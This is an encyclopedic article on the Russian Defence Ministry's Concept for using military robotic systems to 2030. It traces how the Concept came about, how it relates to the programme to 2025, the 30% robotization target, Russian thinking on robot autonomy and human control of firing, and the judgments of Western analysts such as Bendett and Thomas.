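# The Russian Defence Ministry's Concept for Using Military Robotic Systems to 2030

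## What is the Concept, and what is publicly known of its contents?

The "Concept for the Use of Military Robotic Systems in the Period to 2030" (Концепция применения робототехнических комплексов военного назначения на период до 2030 года) is a planning document of Russia's Ministry of Defence. It existed by the end of 2014. Judging by its title, it covers how the armed forces should use robotic systems, a term that in Russian includes uncrewed aircraft and vessels as well as ground vehicles. No published text is known. Outsiders know of the Concept through brief remarks by defence officials and an article by three Russian researchers, which gives the full title and criticises the ministry's planning documents as a group.

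Officials said far more about military robots in general than about the Concept. Their general remarks show how people close to the work thought about robots, but nobody outside the ministry can say which of these ideas the document contains.

### Why the ministry wanted a concept

Russian specialists in the mid-2010s thought their country had started late on military robots. Khripunov, Chirov and Blagodaryashchev (2015), in *Military robotics*, placed Russia behind most developed countries. They rated Russian theoretical research as equal to foreign work, and in places ahead of it, but considered the country's production technology much weaker.

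The other complaint was about organisation. Sergei Popov, who headed the ministry's Main Robotics Research and Testing Centre (the Robotics Centre), said that various departments had dealt with robots separately, without a clear common plan. His interview is available as an undated English translation, Military Review's *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists*, but the Russian original has not been found. A 2016 text from the Russian news agency TASS, Army Recognition's *Russia to develop further robotics amid foreign advanced military robots*, closely matches the interview. It helps in checking the translation but is too similar to count as independent confirmation. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, similarly described uncoordinated design work in an essay for the American Foreign Policy Council.

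As part of the government's answer, the ministry formed the Robotics Centre under a government order of 15 February 2014 and made it the lead research organisation for military robots, responsible for applied research and testing. Russian troops already had some robots. According to Sergei Popov, the number of uncrewed aircraft had grown ninefold since 2011, naval robots fourfold and ground robots threefold. He gave no starting figures, so readers can infer little about the size of the fleet.

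Sergei Popov, the head of the Robotics Centre, justified the new effort by pointing to foreign armies, which had used robots in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria. Pavel Popov, the deputy defence minister, spoke of protecting soldiers' health, the length of Russia's border, and the need to operate on land, on water and underwater in places unsafe for people, such as the Arctic.

### Authors, date and approval

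The earliest known mention of the Concept comes from Pavel Popov, in an interview with the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014) reports him as saying that military research bodies and bodies of military command had jointly developed a concept for using military robots. The report is dated 4 December 2014, so the Concept was drafted no later than that.

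The earliest possible date is harder to establish. Khripunov and colleagues include the Concept in a list of six ministry results, for which they cite two publications that the Robotics Centre issued in 2014: a 36-page handbook on the classification of robots and a 288-page reference book. The citation is consistent with a date of 2014 or slightly earlier, but because it covers the whole list, it does not prove that either book mentions the Concept.

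The sources also disagree about who wrote the Concept. The TASS text that Army Recognition carried says the Robotics Centre "has come up with" it, but this is probably a translation error. When the interviewer asked what else the Ministry of Defence was doing about robots, Sergei Popov listed what existed "in our department", which in that context most naturally means the ministry. The TASS version credits the whole list to the Centre, including a commission chaired by the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. Pavel Popov's account of joint work by researchers and commanders is therefore safer, though the Robotics Centre may well have taken part.

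Sputnik and Sergei Popov both used shorter names for the document, without "to 2030", but they almost certainly meant the same one. Popov's list and the 2015 article's list have the same six items in the same order: the Concept, a research and development programme to 2025, the ministerial commission, new military standards, better-equipped test ranges, and training for specialists.

No available source establishes whether or when the Concept was formally approved. Sergei Popov said that the defence minister approved the 2025 programme in October 2014. Pavel Popov described that programme as "developed and approved" and the Concept only as developed. His wording does not rule out approval of the Concept, because Khripunov and colleagues described both documents simply as "developed" a year after the minister had signed the programme.

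The idea of a robotics concept to 2030 predates the Robotics Centre. In 2009, A. D. Krailyuk and three co-authors published an article in the journal *Mechatronics, Automation, Control* on the foundations of a concept for developing military robotics to 2030. Khripunov and colleagues cite it among earlier works with noteworthy results, but complain that most research of the period addressed single, narrow problems. The article's title refers to developing robots, while the title of the ministry's Concept refers to using them. It is unknown whether the ministry's authors drew on the article.

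### What officials said robots were for

Sergei Popov formally defined robotization as a set of connected organisational and military-technical measures for mastering technologies that need few people or none, so that personnel can stay wholly or partly out of combat and other tasks that threaten life and health. An army that acquires a mine-clearing robot without changing its units, manuals and training meets only part of this definition.

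The need for robots, he said, should follow from the wars that Russia expects to fight and from the specific tasks in them. Suitable tasks have three main features:

- a high risk to human life and health
- considerable complexity and labour
- great responsibility for the result

Popov's own example was mine clearance. He asked why soldiers should risk their lives in a minefield under enemy fire if a robot could do the job, which clearly illustrates the first feature. The other two also apply, although he did not spell them out. Clearing a lane is slow, tiring work that has to cover every stretch of ground, and tired people make mistakes. The result also matters a great deal to the troops who follow, because they will trust the lane and one missed mine can kill them.

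Russia already had a machine for this purpose, the Uran-6, which clears anti-personnel mines and other explosive objects. Engineer troops used it and the Uran-14 firefighting robot in the Centre-2015 exercise at the Donguz and Ashuluk ranges. Popov said all engineer formations and training centres would receive such robots once military trials ended.

The third feature reflects Popov's wish to automate the operations that carry the most responsibility, to limit the harm done by human error. That makes sense for mines, where a commander mainly wants consistency. But in a decision to shoot, great responsibility is usually a reason to keep a person involved, as was Russian practice at the end of the decade.

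Popov also described a robot as a system with many parts. The base is a carrier, which can be any chassis suited to its environment. It carries mission equipment in removable modules: sensors for reconnaissance, navigation and communications devices, computers, electronic warfare equipment, protection, or special tools for the job. The system also includes support: a control post, transport or launch equipment, fuel or charging, spare parts, manuals and a facility for training operators. He said no robot, however clever and autonomous, can do without people. A unit that uses the Uran-6 therefore has to own and maintain more than the vehicle that enters the minefield.

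Military specialists, whose views Khripunov and colleagues summarised, expected robots to make units more effective and reduce deaths, injuries and occupational illness. They also expected robots to extend what a soldier can do and lower the number of soldiers needed in direct combat. One argument was that an army can replace lost equipment faster than lost people.

These expectations did not include numbers, but a 2019 article by two writers on the engineer troops, M. A. Moklyakov and A. M. Bylenkov, later gave some. Thomas (2021) reports their estimates in *Russian Robotics*, a survey of Russian military writing for the US Army. Robots would help with up to half of all engineering support, make dangerous ground missions 1.6 to 1.8 times as efficient, and cut casualties by 30 to 35 percent. Thomas does not give the calculations behind these figures, and they are better read as targets than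 as findings. They also appeared about five years after the Concept, so they cannot be treated as the Concept's own estimates, if it contains any.

### Remote control and levels of autonomy

Most of the robots in these discussions were remote-controlled. An operator steers the machine while watching through its cameras, and the robot makes few or no decisions. But in February 2016 Pavel Popov was already speaking of combat robots able to act independently on the battlefield and of special robot units under a single control system, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016). He was describing the ministry's robotization work in general, and the article does not mention the Concept.

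Russian authors later sorted robots by how much they can do without an operator. Thomas takes one such division from a 2019 article by P. A. Dul'nev and three colleagues in the journal *Military Thought*:

| Type | How it behaves | What it might do in a minefield (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed | Follows a strict program set in advance | Drives a fixed lane at a fixed speed |
| Adaptive | Adjusts itself to changing conditions, using a set of known situations | Recognises a ditch or a wreck and goes round it |
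| Intelligent | Organises its own purposeful actions in real combat conditions | Chooses where to make the breach and changes the plan under fire |

With an intelligent robot, the human would mostly watch, and perhaps decide how to conduct the operation. Thomas reads full autonomy of this kind as a goal that Russia had not reached. In another 2019 article that he cites, Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin write that only a human, working by remote control, could decide to open fire.

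A single machine can also have different levels of autonomy for different functions. Thomas describes the Unikum control system as able to direct ten robots at once, assign them roles, send them to good positions and search for targets, while an operator remained responsible for the attack. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) found that Russian planners expected autonomy to grow gradually and differently for each function, and had not said exactly how much they were aiming for. If the Concept sets such a goal, that goal has not reached the public debate.

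Thomas collected Russian definitions of "robot" going back to the 1980s, and some of them conflict. In 2015, Igor Denisov of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation counted remote-controlled platforms as robots. A group of experts writing in 2016 thought it more rational to reserve the word for systems with artificial intelligence and a high or total level of independence from people. A remotely steered mine-clearer would therefore be a robot under Denisov's definition but not under the one the experts preferred. A target for the number of robots in service means little unless everyone uses the same definition.

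### The 2015 critique

The 2015 article by Khripunov and colleagues is the fullest public discussion of the Concept, but only a few lines concern the document directly. Khripunov and colleagues credit the ministry's documents and measures with stimulating the development of Russian robots and encouraging research. However, they describe the documents as mostly conceptual, fragmentary and local, with general information and not systematic enough.

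Their nine criticisms address the ministry's documents as a group, so they may not all apply to the Concept. Some, such as poorly equipped test ranges, clearly concern the wider effort. Others concern matters central to any document about how to use robots.

The first problem is the most serious. The ministry had no reasoned, quantified case for which tasks need robots and how much robots would contribute to them. Sergei Popov's three features are not enough to choose the tasks, because almost everything soldiers do in combat is dangerous, hard and important. A planner also needs figures to decide whether to spend money on mine clearance, evacuating the wounded or armed reconnaissance.

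The authors found that the requirements for new robots were based on expert opinion instead of figures. Individual views dominated, and these partly reflected the interests of particular departments. This suggests that the departments' old habit of working separately had survived in the new documents.

Better calculation could have corrected for this, but the methods for measuring effectiveness were weak and lacked proper models. No one had an organised record of results from earlier research, tests and use by troops. The people involved also had no agreed terminology, so they could not be sure they were discussing the same machines. The remaining faults were a lack of basic technologies and of a developed system for operating and repairing robots over their lifetime, test methods that did not suit robots, and uncertainty about how to train specialists.

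According to the paper, the practical result was a collection of individual robots, each of a fairly high technical standard but built to different designs and technical solutions. So the problem the ministry had set out to solve remained in 2015.

Their remedy was a "system of robotization", meaning a set of measures with a single purpose and coordinated content, order, deadlines and resources. Much of it is administrative: a shared register of test results and manufacturers, coordination between agencies, and expert review of proposals. They also sought to replace opinion with measurement when deciding whether a task needs a robot. Analysts would compare robots with ordinary weapons, using indicators such as predicted casualties, the limits of physical and mental strain, or dangerous levels of radiation. In the mine-clearance case, they would estimate how many sappers are likely to be killed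 or wounded making a breach under fire, and how far a robot would lower that number.

The paper also calls for a virtual test environment where designers could try out a robot against different terrain, weather and enemy countermeasures before building it. It says effectiveness depends on the robot's functional capabilities, its operators' qualifications and the quality of control over its use. It proposes judging results by combat measures (losses avoided, damage to the enemy, speed), the probability of completing the task, reliability, ease of repair and cost.

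They gave priority to a method for choosing tasks, models of effectiveness and a training system, and thought all three were possible within three years. Sergei Popov, the head of the ministry's lead research body, listed his Centre's priorities in the 2016 interview, and they closely match this research agenda, including the phrases about a "rational nomenclature" of robots and the virtual testing of designs. He evidently accepted that this work remained to be done, which makes it less likely that the Concept had already done it.

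Progress on at least one point was slow. In *Classification of Military Robotic Systems*, Panamareva, Antropov and Khusnutdinov (2022), of the ministry's ERA technology park, wrote that military robots still had no clear system of classification, standardisation and unification. In *Robotization of the Battlefield*, Burenok (2025) listed scientific problems that Russia still had to solve before robots could make up for the shortcomings of its existing ground weapons.

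## How did the Concept fit with the programme to 2025 and later plans?

The ministry's two main robotics documents are the Concept and "Creation of Advanced Military Robotics to 2025, with a forecast to 2030" (the 2025 programme, or Robotization-2025). Their titles suggest that the Concept covers how the armed forces should use robots and the 2025 programme covers how Russia should create them. The 2025 programme is a comprehensive target programme, meaning a plan that links separate research and development projects to one goal.

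Ideally, commanders first decide how they want to use a robot, for example to open lanes through minefields ahead of tanks. Designers can then work out how heavy it must be, how far away its operator can sit and how many the army needs. Events in 2014 followed roughly this order, but the Concept seems to have given designers less guidance than its title suggests.

### The order of events

Officials' statements do not make clear whether anyone formally approved the Concept. According to Thomas, V. Lukyanchik, O. Bunin and D. Koryakin wrote in the army magazine *Armeyskiy Sbornik* in 2018 that the General Staff approved it on 22 August 2014. Their article was about a robot that guides aircraft to targets, so they probably mentioned the Concept only as background. No known official statement confirms the date, but nothing contradicts it.

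The defence minister approved the 2025 programme about two months later, in October, so the 2025 in its title is the year it runs to. The Sputnik report in December was the first known public mention of the Concept.

According to Thomas, the Concept led to the 2025 programme, which he describes as more limited and quicker. The dates fit, but two months is a short time to write a plan for all of Russia's military robots, so officials probably drafted the two documents side by side.

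Thomas also takes the Concept's main objective from the 2018 article. The objective is to give weapons a "new quality" that makes missions more effective and lowers losses, through better control, communications, navigation, video surveillance and thermal imaging. This is one of the few known statements about the Concept's contents. It makes the division between the documents less clear, because better cameras and radios are matters of design and the objective does not cover how a commander should use them.

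Still, the division was more than an accident of titles. In April 2017 more than 250 specialists met at Dombai in the North Caucasus for a conference on control systems, which the Defence Ministry supported. The organisers' *Resolution of the 12th Conference "Advanced Systems and Control Problems"* (2017) lists the documents that guided Russian robotics at the time. Among them are two pairs with the same structure:

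| Subject | Document on use | Document on creation |
|---|---|---|
| Military robots in general | The Concept, to 2030 | The 2025 programme, to 2025 with a forecast to 2030 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | A concept for using the uncrewed aircraft of state aviation, to 2030 | A programme shared between agencies for creating uncrewed aircraft and supplying them, to 2025 |

In both cases, the plans for using the systems extended further into the future than the plans for developing them. The detailed thinking about drones may be in the separate concept for aircraft, so the scope of the main concept is unclear.

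### The 2025 programme and the money for it

Little of the programme's text is public. In a discussion published by CNAS (2020), a US think tank, Samuel Bendett called the programme a classified document and said it set out the development of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, and surface and underwater vessels over the decade from 2014. He also suspected that the ministry had changed it after Russia's experience in Syria.

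Sergei Popov described the programme's purpose more modestly, as helping to coordinate research, which addressed his complaint that departments had worked on robots separately. The contents of the programme's forecast to 2030 are unknown, but the forecast gives it the same final year as the Concept, which suggests that the ministry meant the two to run together.

Russia needed money from the State Armament Programme, its ten-year plan for developing, buying and maintaining weapons, as well as a research programme to put many robots into units. It had planned a new State Armament Programme for 2016–2025, which may explain why the robotics programme ended in 2025. The new plan started two years late, and the 2011–2020 plan remained in force until then.

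The delay mattered because the older plan had put very little money into robots, according to Re: Russia's *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), a summary of research by the RAND Corporation. The new plan, for 2018–2027, gave priority to drones, combat robots and artificial intelligence. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, called it "inherently innovative", as quoted by Bendett in AFPC's *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military*. So for its first three years, the 2025 programme ran alongside an armament plan that included little money for the programme's results.

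### The commission, the conference and the Advanced Research Foundation

Defence Minister Shoigu chaired the ministry's Commission for the Development of Robotic Systems for Military Purposes, so the commission could in principle overrule departments that preferred their own projects. Allik and colleagues take his role as a sign of high-level interest, but note that there is no public information on the scale of the research and development.

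From 2016 the ministry also held a conference called "Robotization of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation". Its aims, according to Bendett's essay for the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), were to work out what the forces would need over the next 10 to 20 years and to agree on a common approach between departments. (In the CNAS discussion he dated the annual event from 2017, but Sergei Popov described the first one soon after it took place.)

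More than 950 specialists attended that first conference, held on 10 February 2016 at Patriot Park near Moscow. In the interview that Military Review translated, Popov said exhibitors showed over 150 machines and technologies. Companies had developed dozens of the models on their own initiative, including the MARS A-800, an all-terrain vehicle that follows infantry. If companies build robots first and then show them to the army, the ministry has to find a use for what already exists, the reverse of the order the two documents imply.

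The Advanced Research Foundation worked on longer-term technology. Russia set it up under a law of October 2012, before either document existed. RallyPoint's *Red Robots Rising*, a copy of Bendett's essay, compares the foundation to DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research. The foundation's best-known ground robot is Marker, an experimental vehicle that it developed with the company Androidnaya Tekhnika and showed on video in February 2019. The foundation wanted to reduce the operator's role step by step. Thomas reports that in the intended final version, the operator would only point out the target, and Marker would choose its route and weapon. No known source says whether Marker belonged to the 2025 programme.

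Robots also featured in the ministry's plans for science. In 2016 the minister approved another concept to 2025, for improving military research institutes. It concerned research staff, laboratories and test facilities, though its similar name makes it easy to confuse with the Concept. Lieutenant General Igor Makushev, who chaired the armed forces' Military Scientific Committee, said that robotic systems had the "key role" in weapons development, according to Military Review's *The Ministry of Defense demands "smart weapons"*.

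### Where the 30% target came from

The best-known number in Russian robot planning is 30%, but writers disagree about what it measures. The earliest known version is in The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), a news text that the blog reposted on 4 January that year. The text predicted that remotely controlled and robotic platforms would provide about 30% of Russian combat power in ten years, supposedly the goal of a research and development programme that the "Military Industrial Committee" had approved.

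The plan described in the news text resembles the 2025 programme and has the same end date, but the approving body is different. The committee and the defence minister may both have approved the 2025 programme, or the news text may have been about another plan.

A second, better-sourced version comes from S. Popov, almost certainly the head of the Robotics Centre, who wrote in *Armeyskiy Sbornik* in 2017 that robots should make up 30% of the army's weapons and hardware by 2025. Thomas repeats the figure but does not link it to the Concept or to the 2025 programme.

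The same percentage appears in Russian writing about the United States. Allik and colleagues quote a 2016 article by Sergei Makarenko, who wrote that US forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030. Russian planners may have taken the number from what they believed about US plans and set the date five years earlier. That would fit their worry about falling behind, but no direct evidence supports it.

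By 2023 the 30% figure had become a general statement about Russian military plans. Re: Russia summarised RAND research by Marcinek and Han (2023), *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. According to the summary, they thought Russia could reach 30% by 2025 only on paper, because official documents used terms such as "robotic systems" for ordinary automation of manual equipment.

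A target of 30% of combat power would be far harder to meet than a target of 30% of equipment. In a brigade with 70 tanks and 30 small mine-clearing robots, for example, robots would make up 30% of the machines but provide almost none of the firepower.

None of these sources links the figure to the Concept. The 2016 blog post comes closest to linking it to the 2025 programme, but that link depends on a guess about which programme the text meant. The figure is best treated as an ambition officials shared, not as a known provision of either document.

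### Further attempts to decide how to use robots

After 2014 Russian specialists kept asking for the kind of guidance that a concept of use should provide. In 2016 I. B. Sheremet, N. A. Rudianov, A. V. Ryabov and V. S. Khrushchev published an article whose title calls for a concept for building and using autonomous military robots. They evidently thought that existing documents did not deal properly with machines that act without an operator. *Robotization of the battlefield and its possible impact*, a later Russian article, cites their work.

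Rudianov and Khrushchev returned to the subject in the journal *Military Thought* in 2019. Thomas reports that a concept for autonomous ground robots was still only a goal. Rudianov and Khrushchev argued that such robots would be harder to jam, could travel as far as their power supply allowed, and would need fewer operators, but according to Thomas they did not discuss any problems.

By 2017 there was also a concept for robotizing ground and naval weapons and equipment to 2025, which the Dombai resolution lists next to the Concept. The 2025 document's title concerns equipment, so it may have described which vehicles and ships to robotize more than how to fight with them.

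The conference organisers counted the Concept among their guiding documents, but they said in the resolution that scenarios for using robots received too little research. The army therefore could not draw up requirements for new robots far enough in advance, or coordinate work on the technologies they would need. Among other gaps, robot operators had too little say in the technical documents, and designers paid too little attention to connecting robots with the systems that commanders use to control troops. Almost three years after the General Staff reportedly approved the Concept, the organisers asked the ministry to propose research on scenarios of use.

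Individual officers tried to fill the gap by writing in military journals. Thomas describes P. A. Dul'nev's 2017 proposal for a robot-assisted attack on a fortified town. Light robots and drones would first scout and destroy mortars and heavy machine guns. Heavy robots with tank-like armour would then advance under artillery fire, while medium and light robots covered them and remotely controlled vehicles carried explosives to the target. Dul'nev said this would be difficult because each type of robot had its own control system, so the groups could not easily work together.

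S. A. Sychev took a more general approach in 2019, with four principles for formations that combine robots and crewed vehicles:

- Functional inequality and imbalance: against an equal or stronger enemy, robots should take the tasks that usually cost many lives, reach places that people cannot, and shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it.
- Structural and functional reconfiguration: commanders should be able to regroup robots and give them new roles during a task.
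- Integration: robots should combine several functions and share information, so that others can adjust if a system on one of them fails.
- Synchronization: software should coordinate the robots' actions, warn them of likely threats and update their priorities as the situation changes.

Sychev's principles describe what a good robotic force could do. A company commander could make little use of them with the machines of 2019, most of which needed an operator's constant attention. Integration and synchronization in particular depended on software and communications that Russia was still developing.

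### The "virtual absence of a unified concept"

In November 2019 the ministry asked defence companies to propose tactics for robots in urban and coastal combat. The Combined Arms Academy, which trains army officers, was to review the proposals in early 2020. Defense One's *Russia’s Military Is Writing an Armed-Robot Playbook* quotes the state news agency RIA Novosti as saying that the request addressed "the virtual absence of a unified concept" for using military robots.

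Taken literally, this statement implies that the Concept did not exist. But Eurasia Diary's *Russia to create new tactics for using robots in urban warfare* suggests that it came from an unnamed person in the defence industry, not the ministry. That person may not have known what the Concept said. They are less likely to have been unaware that it existed, because the Dombai resolution had named it two years earlier at a conference with more than 100 organisations.

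A better explanation is that the Concept and the 2019 request worked at different levels. A ministry can have a document on the general purpose of robots and still lack instructions for a platoon that has to clear a street using a robot. The General Staff also approved the Concept before Russia began its campaign in Syria in 2015, so the Concept could not have used lessons from that war. The word "unified" also matters, because by 2017 Russia had separate documents on robots in general, uncrewed aircraft, and ground and naval equipment, and a person could reasonably complain that nobody had combined them.

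Others close to the work also described the question as open. Sergei Popov said in 2016 that researchers still needed to work out the forms and methods of combat use and the composition of robotic units. In December 2019 the army's commander-in-chief, Oleg Salyukov, spoke of the effort to "develop the theory of their combat employment", according to Al Defaiya's *Russia Starts Developing Combat Robotic Vehicles* (2020). Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, judged that Russia had not fully developed its concepts and tactics before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He thought this work may have been going on under the Concept, the 2025 programme and the concept for ground and naval equipment. Most likely, the Concept existed but did not settle how units should fight with robots.

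### Forecasts for 2030

Mikhail Medvedev, who directed a robotics institute at Southern Federal University, expected a Russian military of mostly autonomous robots by 2030, the Concept's final year. C4ISRNET's *Russian roboticist sees all-but-lethal autonomous weapon systems by 2030* quotes him as saying that military drones would "make all decisions except firing the weapon". He thought the first autonomous machines might enter service as early as 2023.

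Medvedev took the timeline in his forecast from the official roadmap for military robotics, which also called for robots to make up a growing share of the forces. The Dombai resolution lists a roadmap for military robotic systems separately from the Concept, so his forecast is not evidence of what the Concept says about autonomy.

Experts at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute suggested in 2019 that intelligent systems should help robots make decisions about movement and using weapons. Thomas reads this as support for robots that fire independently, which goes further than Medvedev did. Russian planners were more cautious than Medvedev about timing. Allik and colleagues reported in 2021 that the planners expected some use of robots by 2025, at least in cities, but did not expect to use ground robots to their full extent for another 10 to 15 years, which would be 2031 at the earliest,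 after the period that the Concept covers.

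## What did Samuel Bendett and other Western analysts make of the plans?

Western analysts wrote a good deal about Russia's military robots after 2017 but very little about the Concept. At least three mentioned it by name: Timothy Thomas in 2021, Anna Nadibaidze in 2022 and Samuel Bendett in 2024. None of them had a published text of the Concept to work from. Most of their conclusions, and those of other analysts, are about the 2025 programme or Russian robotics in general, and apply to the Concept only indirectly.

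### How Bendett's view changed

In his December 2017 essay *Red Robots Rising*, Bendett called the move from scattered design work to managed development the most important aspect of the future of Russia's uncrewed systems. As evidence, he cited the 2025 programme, Shoigu's commission, the annual robotics conference and the Advanced Research Foundation. He did not mention the Concept, which suggests that it had attracted little notice abroad.

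Bendett thought Russia might field robots sooner than its Western or even Asian rivals, because it now designed, tested and bought equipment faster than before and its Defence Ministry had no inquisitive parliament to satisfy. He did not think speed alone would give Russia a better force than the United States. He thought the effort could go wrong because several new offices had overlapping duties and could get in each other's way, or because the armed forces wanted more technology than the budget might allow.

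The ministry's new offices showed that it had organised itself, but were weaker evidence that its robots would work. Within months Bendett was writing more cautiously. In March 2018 Shoigu said that serial production of combat robots might start that year. Bendett (2018), in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, considered the statement significant but saw little evidence of when such machines would enter service. Shoigu had spoken of remote-controlled vehicles, and Bendett concluded that true autonomy for ground robots was "proving elusive".

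He also raised practical questions that the announcements left open. The cameras, engines and weapons of ground robots had little protection against heavy machine guns, mines or mortars. Russia had not said whether it would treat the robots as expendable. If it meant to keep them, it would need a way to recover and repair them quickly. Bendett thought the robots' success would depend on solving such problems.

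By 2019 Bendett had more evidence from combat to draw on, mostly about aerial drones. In his essay for AFPC, he called Russia's use of drones in Syria unprecedented, but pointed out that the longest-range model, the Forpost, was an older Israeli design that Russia assembled under licence. Ground robots had done worse. Defense One reported that November that nearly all the major systems of the Uran-9, a ten-ton armed robot, had failed in Syria, and called developing a unified concept of operations "the hard part".

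Bendett's (2020) briefing slides, *Russian Military Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Developments*, quoted the ministry's leaders as wanting to "work ahead of the curve" instead of copying other countries. The slides listed Russian-made components and domestic technical expertise among the goals and challenges, so the leaders were aiming to get ahead while still short of both.

Bendett gave a fuller account in his chapter on robots for Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021). The chapter came out five months before Russia invaded Ukraine. He wrote that drone units had spread through the whole force, from tank brigades to the railway troops, but ground robots were still on trial. The ministry planned a unit of 20 Uran-9s to study over the next few years how to use them in combat. The lessons would feed into its "drafting of concepts"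 for military robots. Bendett thought a clash between Russian and enemy robots could be many years away, which gave the ministry time to work those concepts out.

Bendett first judged Russia by its institutions, then by its trials, and finally by its readiness for a large war. His assessment of its ground robots became less favourable with each new kind of evidence. In 2024 he judged that Russia had invaded Ukraine without fully developed concepts and tactics for using them.

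### Did the documents steer development?

Thomas, who wrote his survey at the US research organisation MITRE, comes closest to saying that they did. He wrote that several documents, including the Concept, had "codified" Russia's use of military robots, and that the Concept led to the 2025 programme. But he relied on only two sources, an interview that Sergei Popov gave to the magazine *Oriyentir* in 2017 and the 2018 article about a robot that guides aircraft.

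Thomas also found no general statement of where Russian robotics was heading. Valery Gerasimov, the Chief of the General Staff, had mentioned robots in five of seven speeches to the Academy of Military Science, but gave no specific direction beyond the growing importance of drones. This may mean that the Concept set no clear course, or only that Gerasimov did not want to discuss an unpublished document.

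Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, lists the Concept and the 2025 programme together and says that the ministry adopted both in 2014. She connects them with the 30% target, but it is unclear from her wording whether the target belongs to both documents or only to the programme. One of her sources is a report of 6 November 2014 by the Russian news outlet RBC, so the ministry was promising the figure within weeks of approving the programme and more than a year before the blog post of January 2016. This timing makes it more likely that the target came from the 2025 programme, but it is little evidence about the Concept. It also remains unclear what the 30% measures, because RBC's headline refers to the share of robots among armaments and Nadibaidze to the share of combat power.

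She describes Russian innovation as top-down. The state sets up a national project, working group or commission, and state companies and institutes do most of the work. Documents ought therefore to matter, although she also reports a complaint that the Advanced Research Foundation only supports ideas that others have developed and does not start projects itself.

Bendett's Chatham House chapter gives the best evidence that events nobody could have planned for in 2014 drove Russia's drone development. Russia had no drones that could strike distant targets in Syria, so it had to send pilots, and this experience pushed the ministry to develop longer-range armed drones. In the 2020 war over Nagorny Karabakh, Azerbaijan used armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Afterwards the Russian ministry asked industry to speed up its work on both.

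The state corporation Rostec built its Udar robot on the BMP-3, an armoured vehicle that soldiers already knew, because a new design would have taken many years. The ministry sometimes took the lead. In 2019 it took over the Shturm, a robot on a T-72 tank chassis, to turn it into a vehicle for urban combat, and it signed the first contract in August 2021. Still, the 2014 plans seem to have done more to organise the work than to decide which robots Russia built, which depended more on wars and the vehicles already available.

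### Was Russia catching up?

The most worried assessment came from Estonia, which borders Russia. In a February 2021 study of Russian robotics for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Tallinn, Allik and colleagues thought the technological gap between Russian and Western forces was gradually closing. Russia's drones had performed very poorly in Georgia in 2008, but by the time of the study they were finding targets for Russian artillery in Ukraine and checking the damage afterwards.

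The ICDS analysts argued that although many of Russia's field trials went badly, its forces and industry learned things from them that many NATO members had no chance to learn. They thought a country that fields imperfect robots early may end up ahead of one that waits for a perfect design, so they urged NATO to use prototypes in its exercises. But they expected many of the robots at Russian exhibitions never to become real capabilities, and thought that underfunded civilian science or an industry unable to deliver could hold Russia back.

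Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a CNA study for the US Department of Defense, reported that some Russians feared heavy dependence on state money discouraged initiative and technological risk-taking in artificial intelligence. This seems at odds with the picture above, but both accounts can be true, because an army may be willing to try out a poor robot in Syria while the organisations that develop its software avoid risky research.

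The Russian articles that Thomas collected suggest that Russia was slow to fix the faults in its military robots. In 2015 L. N. Ilyin and two co-authors wrote that developers and users of ground robots misunderstood each other, that the machines ran out of energy too easily, and that remote control worked only within line of sight. Thomas guessed that new institutions might since have solved many of these problems. But a 2018 article counted at least 600 failures of military drones under warranty in five years, and blamed 80% of them on defective commercial components. In 2019 Russian writers were still discussing how to repair armed robots in the field and how to clean their gun barrels.

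In an Estonian study, Allik and colleagues cited estimates that Russia had the world's second-largest drone fleet, but wrote that it had yet to develop a drone capable of strikes, which put it almost two decades behind the United States. Marcinek and Han, like Bendett, say that Russia's first armed drone entered service in late 2020, so the study was slightly out of date when it appeared. Even by that date, Russia was about 19 years behind the United States. In January 2022 Nadibaidze reported that Russia was still slower than the United States, China and Israel to create and adopt new drone models.

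In a 2023 RAND study of robotization in general, Marcinek and Han considered whether Russia needed to catch up at all. Some Russian strategists wanted an "asymmetric response", in which Russia would field so many cheap robots that expensive American weapons no longer made economic sense, instead of trying to match those weapons. If a million-dollar missile destroys a ten-thousand-dollar robot, for example, the side with the missiles may run out of money first. Another Chatham House chapter, on artificial intelligence, also reports that the General Staff had repeatedly expressed interest in asymmetric responses to high-tech opponents. Marcinek and Han added that the poor performance and low morale of Russian troops in Ukraine could make robots more attractive to Moscow.

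The idea depends on the robots being cheap, but according to Re: Russia's summary, Russian researchers themselves described their robots as too costly for mass use, prone to breakdowns and less efficient than systems with human operators. Up to 80% of the components came from abroad, which left production exposed to the 2022 sanctions. The RAND researchers still thought Russia could succeed in particular areas, because it trains many scientists and engineers and has long obtained foreign technology through espionage and covert suppliers.

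Nadibaidze adds prestige as a motive, since Russian leaders see advanced technology, like space exploration and nuclear weapons, as a mark of a great power. She quotes Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a think tank, who called combat robots a symbol of the armed forces' renaissance and a promising export. A robot can impress foreign buyers at an exhibition without being much use in battle, so prestige could keep a weak project going.

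### How far would Russia hand decisions to machines?

Analysts broadly agreed that people still controlled the robots Russia was using. They disagreed about whether Russia wanted to keep it that way.

Bendett's view of whether Russia would keep humans in control of armed robots changed little between 2017 and 2020. In 2017 he thought the Russians shared the international view that people should keep meaningful control of weapons with artificial intelligence. He cited the director of the company that makes the Uran robots, who said that humans would make the final decision to fire. Bendett's 2020 slides describe a drive for greater autonomy, but with a human "in the loop". Edmonds and colleagues found that most in the Russian military also favoured keeping a human involved, because they worried about the unintended consequences of leaving decisions to machines. Others in the Russian debate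 expected total autonomy to become inevitable, partly because of what they believed the United States was planning.

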